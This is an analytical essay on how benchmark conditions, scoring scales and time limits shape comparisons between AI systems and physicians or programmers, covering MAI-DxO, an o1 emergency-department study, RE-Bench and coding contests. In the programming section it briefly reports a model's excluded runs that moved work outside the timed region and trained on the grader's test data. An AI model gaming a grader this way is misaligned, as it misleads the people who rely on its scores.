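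EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the rounded scores. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported the ratios below in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Cases and conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio of scores | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | Physician errors per AI error |
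| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal cases, closed-book | 22% | 83% | 3.7 | 61 | 17 | 4.6 |
| Journal cases, open-book | 36% | 83% | 2.3 | 47 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Emergency patients | 47% | 80% | 1.7 | 33 | 5 | 2.7 |

News reports took different ratios from the same study. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) appears to have rounded up the closed-book ratio. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) both said "more than twice as accurate", which matches the open-book ratio. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, opened with the 1.7 ratio for emergency patients. All of these figures are defensible, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much it depended on the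 conditions.

The AI's advantage shrinks with each row on all four measures, including the odds ratio, so the percentage scale alone does not explain the change. Relative to the AI, the physicians did better with references than without, and better still on the emergency patients.

References roughly doubled the physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis. If the open-book and closed-book physicians were equally able, the closed-book rule accounts for 14 points of the AI's 61-point lead, or just under a quarter, and for about a quarter of the lead in log odds. So the critics were right that the rule exaggerated the AI's lead, but most of the lead remained without it.

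Even that quarter is uncertain. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* study, the open-book physicians spent $4,725 per case, while the closed-book physicians of 2025 had spent $2,963. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from investigating more thoroughly, perhaps because the references suggested further tests. If any physicians found the original article online, they would also have had the answer, and 36% would overstate how much references help with reasoning. References could also help an AI. The models in the 2025 test could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and they might have scored higher with a search tool.

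The cost claims changed too. According to 字母榜, the standard version of MAI-DxO cost $5,430 per case, about 15% more than the open-book physicians. A version with a budget got 80.9% of cases right for $2,241 per case, less than half of what the physicians spent. Both versions were far more accurate than the physicians. All of these costs are list prices in a simulation.

### Cases chosen for being hard

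Nori and colleagues point out that the journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value, so low scores from physicians are expected. The journal did not select cases based on these physicians' own mistakes, so their score is a fair measure of how generalists do on such cases, unlike the human score of 0% on word puzzles that researchers had picked because people failed them. Applying the physicians' score to ordinary patients would be misleading.

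The physicians' score rose from 36% on the journal's cases to 47% on the emergency patients, while the AI's fell from 83% to 80%. The emergency patients were easier for the physicians but, if anything, slightly harder for the AI. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that the medical exam questions students found hardest were only slightly harder than the rest for models. Picking cases that are hard for doctors therefore increases the AI's apparent superiority. Here it widened the gap from 33 points to 47, if the physicians had the same access to references in both tests. EconoTimes and 字母榜 do not report whether the physicians could use references for the emergency patients. If they could not, the closed-book row is the right comparison, and picking hard cases widened the gap by 28 points rather than 14.

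Hard cases could also make the AI look less able than it is. On the journal's cases, o3 alone scored 78.6% in 2025 and GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% in the *Science* study. The newer generation of model may have scored barely higher because some cases are impossible to get right, for example when the judge is too strict or the gatekeeper's invented findings are misleading. If a tenth of the cases were like this, and nobody got credit for them, the scores on the rest would be about 92% for MAI-DxO and 40% for the open-book physicians, and the odds ratio would be about 18 instead of 9. There is no direct evidence that a tenth of the cases are faulty, but the open-book comparison could understate the AI's lead as well as overstate it.

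The journal cases also included no healthy patients or harmless complaints, which Nori and colleagues say kept them from measuring false positives. Ng's example was a sore throat, which is usually viral. Nobody knew whether the system would order a biopsy for every patient with one to rule out a rare cancer. Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, and that a diagnostic system wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. It would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case, and none of them would show up in its score on SDBench's journal cases. Generalists spend their careers avoiding such mistakes, but they get no credit for that on this test. The emergency patients are a better sample, but a score for naming the right diagnosis still doesn't show how often a system would alarm people who have nothing wrong with them.

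### One doctor or a whole hospital

The physicians in these tests were generalists who worked alone. In practice, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the final diagnosis. 박 reports that TechCrunch raised this objection to the *Science* study, and IT之家 also notes that specialists or teams from several disciplines would normally handle such cases.

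Nori and colleagues had raised the issue themselves. They wrote that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, and they asked, without answering, whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists. But they asked this under the heading "Explaining superhuman performance", and a comparison with generalists alone does not justify the word "superhuman". Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* makes only the better-supported claim that the system was more accurate than baseline models and "the physician cohort we tested against".

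Hospital teams have already diagnosed all 304 cases, so the results don't show that the AI can solve cases that medicine cannot, which is one way to read the headlines. The answer key comes from diagnoses that the hospitals eventually reached and the journal was willing to publish. Hospital teams would not necessarily score 100%, though, because unsolved cases are unlikely to get into such a collection and the original doctors had days or weeks with the patient.

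A team of doctors could score much higher than one doctor alone. If five open-book generalists each had a 36% chance of getting any given case right, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would be right 89% of the time. A real team of generalists would do worse, because the same cases tend to be hard for everyone and the others would have to recognise the right answer when they heard it. Specialists might do much better than 36% each on cases in their own field. The studies measured neither teams nor specialists working in their own field, so it is unknown whether MAI-DxO would beat a good hospital team.

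Some commentary on the *Science* paper, such as 字母榜's, instead describes the mismatch as a team of AI doctors against human doctors working alone. That objection is weak because the five AI doctors are all the same model, and GPT-5 without the panel still scored 78.9%, 43 points more than the open-book physicians. The panel added only 4.3 points, though it also cut the cost per case by about $3,000. IT之家 similarly attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models.

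Nori and colleagues accept that generalists might refer such cases to specialists, but say the results still suggest possible gains in accuracy, "especially when considering clinicians working in remote and under-resourced settings". In those settings, a generalist working alone is a reasonable comparison, but the closed-book score is the wrong one to use if the generalist has an internet connection.

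The simulation weakens this reply by making every test available. In a case from June 2025 about a breathless 63-year-old woman, MAI-DxO ordered a CT-guided needle biopsy, laboratory stains on the tissue, and a test for one gene mutation. The gatekeeper immediately supplied invented results, since the published case did not include any. A clinic with no specialists may well have no CT scanner either. The authors acknowledge that a practical system would have to account for which tests are available locally. The version that can only ask questions, and cannot order tests, might be closer to what a remote clinic could use, and comparing it with a generalist under the same restriction would test their argument better.

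A health service deciding what to do with patients who now see only a generalist needs to know how AI and doctors compare. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, regard that contest as the wrong question for the future of healthcare, which goes too far if it means the comparison is worthless. The health service would also need to know what happens to those patients afterwards, which a simulation built from old cases cannot show. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which, EconoTimes reports, patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

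## Emergency patients known only from their records

In Microsoft's simulation, MAI-DxO could order any test and always got a result, but emergency doctors often have to decide before any results arrive. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on a Boston hospital's records of real emergency patients from three points in their care.

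Their article appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026 and reports six experiments. Five tested OpenAI's o1-preview on prepared cases. The emergency experiment tested the full version, o1, although Fortune (2026) attributed that result to o1-preview. OpenAI released both models in 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

### Seventy-six patients at three moments

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly selected 80 patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, all admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 patients.

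The researchers took text from each patient's record at three stages. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how soon the patient needs to see a doctor. The triage text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The text from the end of the emergency visit contained the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, plus laboratory results and scan reports. The text from admission contained the next team of doctors' notes, including their assessment and plan.

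Two attending internists (fully qualified senior doctors who specialise in general adult medicine) read the same text as o1. At each stage, o1 and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis).

Two other internists reviewed each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis, then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. On their scale of 0 to 5, a 4 or 5 meant that the list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it. They gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists and discussed the rest, though many of those disagreements may not have affected whether a list scored at least 4.

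Doctors and language models write in different styles, so another language model first put all the lists into one format. This mostly hid their source. One grader could not tell who had written 84% of the lists, but correctly identified the source of another 15%. The other grader could not tell for 94%.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Gap to Physician 1 / 2 (points) | Odds ratio to Physician 1 / 2 |
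| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 12 / 17 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| After the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 11 / 20 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 3 / 12 | 1.2 / 1.9 |

o1 scored higher than both physicians at every stage, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages. At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than Physician 1 and 13 more than Physician 2. At admission, it was right about two more than Physician 1 and nine more than Physician 2.

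### Scarce information and the size of the lead

Brodeur and colleagues write that the gap was widest at triage, where there was the least information. Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, repeated this in June. The data only weakly support the conclusion that AI gains most when information is missing.

The AI's lead was widest at triage only against Physician 1. Against Physician 2, it was widest at the second stage, after the emergency doctor had examined the patient and ordered tests. The AI beat the physicians' average score by 14.5 points at triage, 15.1 at the second stage and 7.2 at admission. Brodeur's own description to Digital Health Insights fits these figures better: the model did well at both emergency stages, and its performance and the physicians' then converged.

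Part of that convergence comes from the percentage scale, which shrinks gaps near 100%. If o1's odds ratio against Physician 1 had stayed at its triage value, o1 would have scored about 86% at admission, 7 points above Physician 1's 78.9%. The scale therefore accounts for about half of the gap's fall from 12 points to 3. The other half amounts to three or four patients. Against Physician 2, the same calculation predicts a gap of 13 points at admission. The actual gap was 12, so the scale accounts for nearly all of that narrowing.

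Seventy-six patients are too few to show whether the rest is real. Each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. By a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent, o1's odds ratio against Physician 1 could have doubled between triage and admission or fallen to a quarter of its starting value. The true range is probably narrower because the same patients appear at every stage, but it would still be wide.

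Even if the scores really did converge, the amount of missing information might have had little to do with it. By the time patients were admitted, their records included other doctors' opinions about what was wrong. If those doctors had already worked out the diagnosis, o1 and both physicians could have put it on their lists, and that alone would have made their scores converge.

Another study from April 2026 seems to conflict with o1's strong result at triage. According to HealthDay (2026), Rao and colleagues found that language models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, which was o1's task at triage. Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. But according to 2 Minute Medicine, Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, whereas the Boston graders accepted a list if one of its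 five entries was right, so the same list could fail in one study and pass in the other. The models' failure rate also doesn't show how physicians would have done on the same questions.

### What an emergency doctor is trying to do

Some news reports described the result as a win over emergency doctors. The Public's Radio ran a story by the American broadcaster NPR with a headline in which the model did better than "ER doctors". Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, replied in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the study had not tested any emergency doctors. NPR issued a correction and changed the headline to the one used by Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

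Panthagani argues that internists get less practice than emergency doctors at listing diagnoses from very little information. She notes that o1 was ahead at the two stages that emergency doctors usually handle and no better at admission, where internists take over. Her explanation fits this pattern, but the percentage scale and the other doctors' notes could also explain it. "No better" is a little too strong, since o1 was 12 points ahead of Physician 2 at admission. That lead might be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a real difference.

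She is more frustrated by what counted as success on the test. An emergency doctor seeing a patient for the first time mainly wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them. If a list of possible causes of chest pain has only five places, the doctor will favour a heart attack over heartburn, even though heartburn may be more likely. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list may score badly although the doctor did the job properly.

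This partly undercuts her first objection. Practice at triage might raise an emergency doctor's score, but the habit of putting dangerous conditions first might lower it. Testing emergency doctors with the same answer key could therefore have made the AI's lead larger or smaller. The habit would probably lower scores less with these 76 patients than with those in an ordinary waiting room, because all 76 were ill enough to be admitted. For the same reason, the experiment could not show how o1 would handle patients whom doctors can safely send home.

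Panthagani would rather count how often an AI misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar in another experiment, using 18 teaching cases for which doctors had listed the diagnoses that nobody should miss. Given only the triage information, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than attending physicians or residents (doctors still in training) did. The gap was much larger when graders marked how well the reasoning was written up in the same set of cases: o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses and attending physicians on 28 of 80. Naming the diagnoses that nobody should miss is closer to an emergency doctor's main concern, although 18 cases could easily fail to reveal a moderate difference.

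The physicians and the AI in the emergency experiment worked from text alone, which probably disadvantaged the physicians more. Doctors normally look at the patient and ask their own questions. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang that he hears the hesitation in patients' voices and calls other people to investigate. He said the models are very good at combining information that a physician has already collected, but not at all good at the other parts of diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing a patient.

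Real triage also happens with little information. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* emphasised that the AI had to work with incomplete records from the same early moments at which clinicians are still working out what is wrong. This is a good answer to the objection that the researchers made the task artificially hard by withholding information, since the hospital had no test results at triage either. But the AI had only the nurse's written record of a patient whom the nurse had met in person.

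How much this matters depends on the proposed use. Rodman has in mind a program that reads records in the background and warns doctors when they may be going wrong. A physician doing that job would see roughly the same text, so the comparison is reasonable, and o1's lead at triage is evidence that such a program could be useful. It is much weaker evidence that a program could replace the doctor in the room, who can examine the patient.

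Brodeur and colleagues toned down their claim between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint had "superhuman" in its title, and in it they wrote that the model had shown superhuman abilities in every experiment. The journal version's title and abstract omit the word, and the abstract says instead that the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments. The emergency results had barely changed, with o1's triage score going from 65.8% to 67.1%. Even the milder wording is slightly too strong. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than physicians with ordinary reference works, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.4 to 40.9) included zero.

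### When patients supply the information

A triage nurse knows what to ask and what to write down, and o1 benefited from that work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when members of the public have to supply the details themselves. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

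The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to respond to the scenarios as if they had fallen ill at home. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they liked, and mostly used a web search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full written scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

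Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, people left out details, which is partly why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions in people's final answers were correct only slightly more often.

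The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

So a high score on complete cases can drop sharply when nobody has prepared the case. The fall from 95% to 34% doesn't show that doctors are better than AI, because no doctor interviewed these participants. People might also leave out symptoms when talking to a doctor on the telephone, although a doctor would probably ask more follow-up questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. A fair comparison would have doctors and current models interview the same kinds of people, under the same rules about what each can see and hear.

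Bean and colleagues also found that even without users involved, models given the complete scenario chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models were much better at naming an illness than at judging how urgently the person needed help, which supports Panthagani's complaint that a diagnostic score is a poor measure of triage.

### From separate studies to a general claim

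In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made a much broader argument in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their paper, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor check its work tends to make the result worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their prediction that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work, "maybe many" kinds, by 2030.

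They base this on a review of all published articles on AI in medicine since January 2024. Pooling many studies reduces the effect of chance, which is a problem with 76 patients and two physicians, but it does not remove an error that most of the studies share. If text-only tests usually lower doctors' scores more than AI's, pooling a hundred of them will still exaggerate the AI's lead. The evidence also differs between the five tasks. The Boston experiment supports the claim about listing diagnoses, at least against internists reading records. On getting information from patients, Bean and colleagues found that older models did badly with untrained users, while Rodman thinks that models are now very good at it.

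The earlier studies that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison give some support to the claim that doctors make AI worse. On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians with ordinary references scored 74%. On five cases about managing a patient's care, GPT-4 scored 42% alone and 41% with a physician, while physicians with ordinary references scored 34%. But in both studies the doctor and the AI had the same written case, so the doctor had no extra information. A doctor who has examined the patient might catch errors that a doctor reading the same page would miss. Physicians in these studies often used GPT-4's answers badly, which is worrying, but the studies did not test what a physician at the bedside adds.

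The American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted a policy in June that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He conceded on LinkedIn that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but objected that "medicine is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

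Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla, one of the four *JAMA* authors, is a venture capitalist, and his co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). The AMA's members would lose work to autonomous AI. Whyte's concession is still important because it shifts the disagreement from test scores to patient outcomes. His objection is plausible but does not show that a doctor's involvement improves patients' health. A trial could measure that by following everyone who arrives with chest pain, including those sent home, and counting missed heart attacks and needless admissions with and without a doctor overseeing the AI.

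## Programming against the clock

Programmers usually have days or weeks to finish their work, unlike emergency doctors, whose skill includes speed. Tests that compare programmers with AI still need a time limit, and choosing 2 hours rather than 32 hours can reverse the result.

### Two curves that cross

Score-against-time curves plot the best score reached against the time allowed, with one curve for the AI and another for people. The human curve tends to start flat because people have to read first. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a two-hour test he wrote for hiring programmers at the AI company Anthropic, and says people typically spend half of that time understanding the problem. An AI reads much faster and scores early, but it may then run out of useful ideas.

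In an invented example, an AI's score after t hours is 60 × (1 − exp(−t)), which rises quickly and levels off near 60. A person scores nothing in the first hour and 100 × (1 − exp(−(t − 1)/8)) after that, which rises more slowly but approaches 100.

| Hours allowed | AI score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 12 |
| 8 | 60 | 58 |
| 32 | 60 | 98 |

A tester who allowed two hours would report that the AI scored more than four times as high as the person. Eight hours would give a near tie, and 32 hours a clear human win. All three reports would be correct. Switching from percentages to odds would not remove the reversal, because changing the scale does not change which score is higher.

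Performance curves cross when one side starts faster but the other keeps improving. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data science agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, 4, 10 or 20 minutes per problem. It treats a "fast baseline" and "iterative improvement" as different capabilities.

A short time limit can also hide what an AI can do. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent running on Kimi K3 had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. It scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The agent could learn how hard a draft task was only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left too little time to do this and adjust the task.

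### The reversal on RE-Bench

The best-known crossing between AI and human performance comes from RE-Bench, which METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, released in 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as writing faster code for a graphics processor (GPU) and predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. METR had human experts work on the tasks for eight hours at a time and compared their scores with those of AI agents.

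Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a total of two hours. The experts matched the AI by eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 hours. These scores are averages over different tasks, and on some, such as writing GPU code, agents already matched experts at lower cost.

The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each, so 32 hours of human work meant four attempts. Testers can divide an agent's hours into shorter attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which follows METR's method, describes using 16 attempts of two hours each and counting only the best one. Google ran each task 24 times, drew random samples of 16 runs and took the highest score in each sample. It used the average instead for the task about predicting settings, because the agent cannot see its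 own score on that task and so cannot tell which attempt to hand in.

When only the best attempt counts, each extra attempt raises the expected score by less than the one before. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four attempts is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above it, and the best of 32 is only 2.1 above it. This may partly explain why people gained more from long time budgets. An agent that restarts every two hours has more chances to be lucky, but it can't build on what it learned before restarting, as an expert in the sixth hour of a single attempt can.

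The two ratios depend on the scoring scale. RE-Bench measures each score relative to a human-written solution, and a different zero point would change the ratios but not the reversal. It is harder to say whether short or long time limits are more relevant to real work. Hardly any research project has a two-hour deadline, so the AI's early lead is good evidence of who produces the better first version, but not of who would finish the project better.

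### Later models with more time

Google reports results for Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, on the five RE-Bench tasks that need no internet access. With 32 hours in total, it scored about twice as high as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was well below the level at which Google would start to worry that a model could replace a team of its researchers. That level differs from the human score, so the result doesn't show whether people still led at 32 hours.

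Hume's hiring test provides clearer evidence for the same period. More than 1,000 applicants have taken it, trying to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all of them within the original four-hour limit. Hume then rewrote the test and cut the limit to two hours. The next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best human result.

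| Claude Opus 4.5's working conditions | Cycles |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary two-hour session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
| Two hours in a program that gives the model more computing power | 1,579 |
| 11.5 hours in the same program | 1,487 |
| Many hours in an improved version of it | 1,363 |

The model kept improving after two hours, but another 9.5 hours reduced the cycle count by only 6%. When Hume wrote about the test in January 2026, the best human solution produced with unlimited time was still substantially faster than any of these model results. So the best human performance still overtook the models' at some point after two hours.

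The person with the best two-hour result had used Claude 4 heavily, so that tie was between an AI and a person with an older AI. The best solution with unlimited time is the fastest anyone has submitted, so it is a poor guide to what a typical engineer would manage with more time. Claude also had help in the ordinary session. It stopped after wrongly concluding that it had reached the limit of the chip's memory, and found the trick it needed only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible. The more careful runs confirmed that it could beat people in two hours.

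By April 2026, people needed much more time to catch up with AI, at least on tasks with an automatic score. Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview with estimates of what a person could achieve in a given time. On a code-optimization task, a fourfold speedup was estimated to take a person one hour, a 200-fold speedup eight hours and a 300-fold speedup 40 hours. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. It passed the 40-hour threshold on two of the three tasks that had one. On the third, writing a compiler, it passed 77.2% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%.

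The speedup task also shows that people improve more slowly as they spend more time. By these estimates, a person's result grows by a factor of 50 between hour 1 and hour 8, but by a factor of only 1.5 between hour 8 and hour 40. People given more time would therefore not necessarily overtake an AI.

Anthropic excluded the model's invalid runs from the scores. In one task the model had moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it had found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic also judged, mainly from its staff's daily use of the model, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Staff reported that it managed vague, week-long tasks poorly, among other weaknesses. This judgement is much harder to check than a cycle count, but it suggests that people kept their advantage longest on work without a clear score.

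An agent may also fail to use the time it gets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents spent less than half of their budget for calls to the model. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then never changed course, though it had 110 hours left. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, as they spent more effort on retries and repeated experiments. Human and AI results at 32 hours may therefore reflect very different amounts of work.

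### Programming contests

Contest organisers set the time limit for human contestants, who train for these conditions. This makes the human baseline unusually strong and the setting unlike most programming jobs.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students 12 problems, five hours and a single computer, as TechSpot explains. At the 2025 finals, the best human team solved 11 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system received the same problem file, had the same five hours and sent its answers to an official judge. Willison (2025) adds that the system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely, starting ten minutes after the students, and solved 10 problems. Google DeepMind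 (2025) gives its combined time as 677 minutes, which would have put it second. This can exceed the five-hour limit because ICPC adds up the times from the start of the contest to each solved problem.

In the heuristic division of the Japanese site AtCoder's World Tour Finals, contestants spend the whole contest improving their answer to one open-ended problem, so the contest produces something close to a curve of score against time. In July 2025 it lasted ten hours. OpenAI's model led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Their curves crossed during the contest, so a limit of a few hours would probably have given the AI first place.

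The 2026 final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem they expected to suit people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won by a wide margin anyway. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. If he is right, the time people need to catch up with AI rose in one year from under ten hours to several days.

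Problems in the algorithmic division have exact solutions. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved all five in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points and the best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). After two hours, the system had solved three problems and no person had solved more than one. By the end, it had solved five and the runner-up three. The extra five hours therefore reduced its lead from three times as many problems to 1.7 times as many, though the difference stayed at two problems. The system also needed the extra time, since it took about three hours to solve its fourth problem.

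| Contest | Time allowed | AI result | Best human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICPC finals 2025 | 5 hours | 12 of 12 (OpenAI), 10 of 12 (Google) | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic 2025 | 10 hours | Second | First, by about 9.5% |
| AtCoder heuristic 2026 | 2 days | First, by a wide margin | Below the AI |
| AtCoder algorithmic 2026 | 7 hours | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| Olympiad in Informatics 2026 | Same as contestants | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 of 600 |

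The last row comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) tested a system under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and number of submissions. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. Repeated attempts added more points than the training did, raising the score to 468, above the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. These attempts used a method that generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines the best.

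Much less is public about the computing power behind the AtCoder and ICPC results. The OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev described the 2026 AtCoder system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that let it use more computing power during the contest. At the ICPC, OpenAI used several models together. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. The news reports do not give the number of copies that ran at once or the number of processors they ran on, so readers can check that both sides had the same amount of time but not how much work each side did in it.

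### Measuring time, work or money

The same time limit restricts people in ways that hardly affect a machine. Three ICPC students share one computer, so only one of them can type at a time, while an AI system can write solutions to all 12 problems at once. People also get tired. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions when he won in 2025, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) closed submissions from ten in the evening until eight in the morning. This let people sleep without falling behind on submissions, but the rule doesn't stop a program from working through the night.

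Other rules do restrict machines. Contestants in 2026 had to wait five minutes between submissions, so a thousand copies of a model could not try a thousand answers on the judge at once. AtCoder also based the final ranking on test data it had not used during the contest, which limits how much anyone can gain by tuning an answer to the provisional scores.

The best argument for using wall-clock time is that real work has deadlines. A company whose website has crashed wants it fixed as soon as possible and cares little how many processors that takes. Wall-clock time is also easy to measure, and using it avoids having to decide how many minutes of human thought equal a minute of computing.

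If 16 copies of an AI work for two hours beside one person, both sides have spent two hours by the clock, but the AI side has put in 32 hours of work. Counting total working hours, as RE-Bench does, removes this advantage and comes closer to measuring skill. However, the amount of computation in an hour of machine work depends on the hardware. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that a research agent with eight GPUs did about as well in three hours as the strongest rival agents did in 24. It was eight times as fast by the clock, but it used 24 GPU-hours, the same as a rival would use in a day on one GPU.

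People and machines can be compared by cost, which is also what an employer choosing between them has to pay. Google defines its threshold for automating research in terms of "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", and Anthropic's equivalent is whether AI could replace its research staff at competitive costs. Few contests publish a cost, but Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported that its agent used $1,300 of computing to beat 804 people in an AtCoder heuristic contest. If a good programmer costs $100 an hour, the same money would buy 13 hours of work, so a test at equal cost would have to allow a person that long.

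Comparing the two sides at equal cost does not always favour the cheaper one. Suppose the person in the invented example costs $100 an hour and the AI costs $10. A budget of $3,200 buys 32 human hours or 320 AI hours, but the person scores 98 and the AI scores only 60, because the AI stops improving long before its time runs out. If the AI costs $1,000 an hour instead, a budget of $200 produces nearly equal scores, 11 for the AI and 12 for the person, although the AI was far ahead when both had equal time. A comparison by cost also goes out of date when prices change, and it depends on whose salaries the testers use.

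Defenders of the two-hour results can argue that speed is part of what makes AI useful, so comparisons shouldn't correct for it. This seems right when the first adequate answer is worth most, as with a crashed website, but the argument is weaker for code that will run for months. Claude's best solution to Hume's test needs 24% fewer cycles than the one that matched the best person in two hours, and that saving recurs every time the program runs. Somebody paying for those cycles would gladly wait a few more days for a better solution, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

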